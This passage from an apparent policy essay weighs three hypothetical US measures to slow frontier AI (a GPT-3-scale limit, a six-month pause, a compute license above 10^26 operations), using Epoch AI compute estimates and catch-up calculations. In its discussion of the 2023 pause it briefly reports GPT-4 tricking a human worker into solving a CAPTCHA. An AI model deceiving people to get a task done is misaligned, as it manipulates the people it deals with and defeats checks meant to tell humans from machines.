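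Tegmark also thought that tech lobbyists exaggerated the problem of China. He argued that the Communist Party had been stricter with its technology companies than Washington had been with American ones, and that it would not want one of them to build something that could overthrow it. This is a stronger reason to expect Beijing to control superintelligence at home than to expect that it would have held back models like GPT-4, which threatened nobody's rule and which Chinese companies badly wanted to match.

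### A license above 10^26 operations in 2024

Six months after the letter, its organizer Anthony Aguirre hoped that Congress would pass a law in 2024, and Gary Marcus was cautiously optimistic too. In early 2024, Congress could have turned the licensing outline by Blumenthal and Hawley into a statute, using the threshold from Biden's executive order. Nobody could then have started a training run above 10^26 operations without approval from a new agency.

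The agency would have had nothing to do for most of the year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above the compute threshold. The estimates for later models are much less certain.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Needed a license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | No |
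| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Perhaps |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Perhaps |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Probably not |

Epoch AI inferred the figure for GPT-4.5 from its test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could be above 10^26. Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 is plausible. A regulator would have had better information, because developers know how much compute they use.

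The first applicant would have been Elon Musk's xAI, probably in the second half of 2024. Hiding the run would have been nearly impossible. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 35,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed, and that many chips cost roughly a billion dollars. xAI had put 100,000 of them in one building in Memphis, and local newspapers wrote about the building's power supply.

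The license would have delayed Grok 3 by an amount that depended on what xAI had to prove. Checking that xAI had tested its earlier models and protected their weights might have taken a few weeks. Requiring evidence that the new model would be safe could have stopped the training run for years. Either way, the license would have had little effect on the frontier before the middle of 2025, because other companies were making most of their progress below the licensing threshold.

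They did so with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or under 7 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were probably among them. Nora Belrose had warned in 2023 that developers would respond to a pause by making permitted models more efficient. In 2024 and 2025, they made models more efficient without a pause because it was cheaper.

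A license for single training runs also does not cover most of the computing that goes into AI development. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or answering users. If the agency had refused a large run, the company could have used those chips for more experiments and improved its methods faster, so the rule would have raised *g* while limiting the size of models.

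### How far the license would have reached abroad

The American rule was written for the models of 2025, but even if it had applied to Chinese developers, their most capable models of 2026 might all have fallen below its threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its V4 Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb its pre-training took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Moonshot's K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It would have reached the threshold only if trained on 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used.

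The lead was also shorter by then. If the agency had refused every application from early 2025 on, and American developers had found no way around the rule, the first formula implies that a follower four months behind would have caught up in four months at *s* = 1 and eight months at *s* = 0.5. With Epoch AI's average lead of seven months, catching up would have taken seven to 14 months. Either range allows enough time for a serious safety review of one model, but not for research that takes years.

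A stricter law could have used the European threshold of 10^25. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above that level, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta published in July 2024. Refusing a license for that Llama model would have kept followers from getting a strong design and a trained network, which a limit of 10^26 would not have done. But developers could soon have built a model as good as GPT-4o within the lower limit. The necessary reduction in compute would take about 15 months at *g* = 3 and about six months at *g* = 16. DeepSeek built R1 with less than half of the compute this limit would have allowed.

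The side effects would have grown with the number of applicants. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. An agency that began with one application would soon have faced dozens, and would have had to hire many more experts or raise the threshold. It would also have had to decide what counts as training, such as whether to add a large model's compute to a smaller model's total when the large model generates practice problems for the smaller one.

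A statute would have been harder to remove than Biden's executive order, because repealing a law takes a vote in both houses of Congress. President Trump could still have chosen a director who approved every application. The license might then have remained as a formality, and a later administration could have made it strict again without passing a new law.

### How the three measures score

The table applies the four tests of a window to each measure. The entries are judgments, and each effect assumes that the United States acts without foreign partners.

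| | Limit at GPT-3's scale, 2020 | Six-month pause, 2023 | License above 10^26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Few companies to watch, but no clear law | Companies could have agreed; governments had no clear law | Yes, once Congress had passed the statute |
| Reason | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Support | Almost none | A majority of the public, but not the leading companies | No majority in Congress |
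| Effect | About 16 months, possibly much more | At most six months, probably far less | Very little before mid-2025 |

The 2020 limit would have had the best effect, but the government had the weakest reason to impose it. Its effect depends mainly on whether Chinese companies would have gone past GPT-3 without an American example. If not, the limit could have lasted for years. If a chatbot built on GPT-3 had caused a worldwide rush in 2022, the limit might have collapsed within months. No plausible value of *s* or *g* makes the reason for the limit stronger. Someone would have had to show the government a frightening model in 2020, and GPT-3 was not one.

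The verdict on 2023 depends on the length of the pause and on how the rule defined a forbidden model. The evidence of danger was stronger than in 2020. The institute's answers to critics mention that GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Six months was too short to delay much, but 18 months might have delayed a whole generation of models without giving up the American lead. The longer pause would have needed far more support than the letter had. Companies refused a six-month pause that would have done them little harm, so it is hard to believe they would have accepted 18 months without a law.

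A fixed compute limit from 2023 would also have become harder to police each year. Lee expects that by the end of 2027 a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Inspectors would then have to check such a site's activity hour by hour, whereas in 2023 they could have watched a few clusters for months at a time.

The effect of a 2024 license would have depended almost entirely on where Congress set the compute threshold and whether the agency could change it. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have bound one company for several months and missed the reasoning models that changed the field. A threshold of 10^25, with agency power to lower it as methods improved and to count post-training compute, would have covered most American frontier developers from the first day. It would not have covered DeepSeek, so its effect would also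 have depended on how much DeepSeek relied on the American models that the license held back. Congress was unlikely to pass this stricter version, since it had not yet passed the weaker one.
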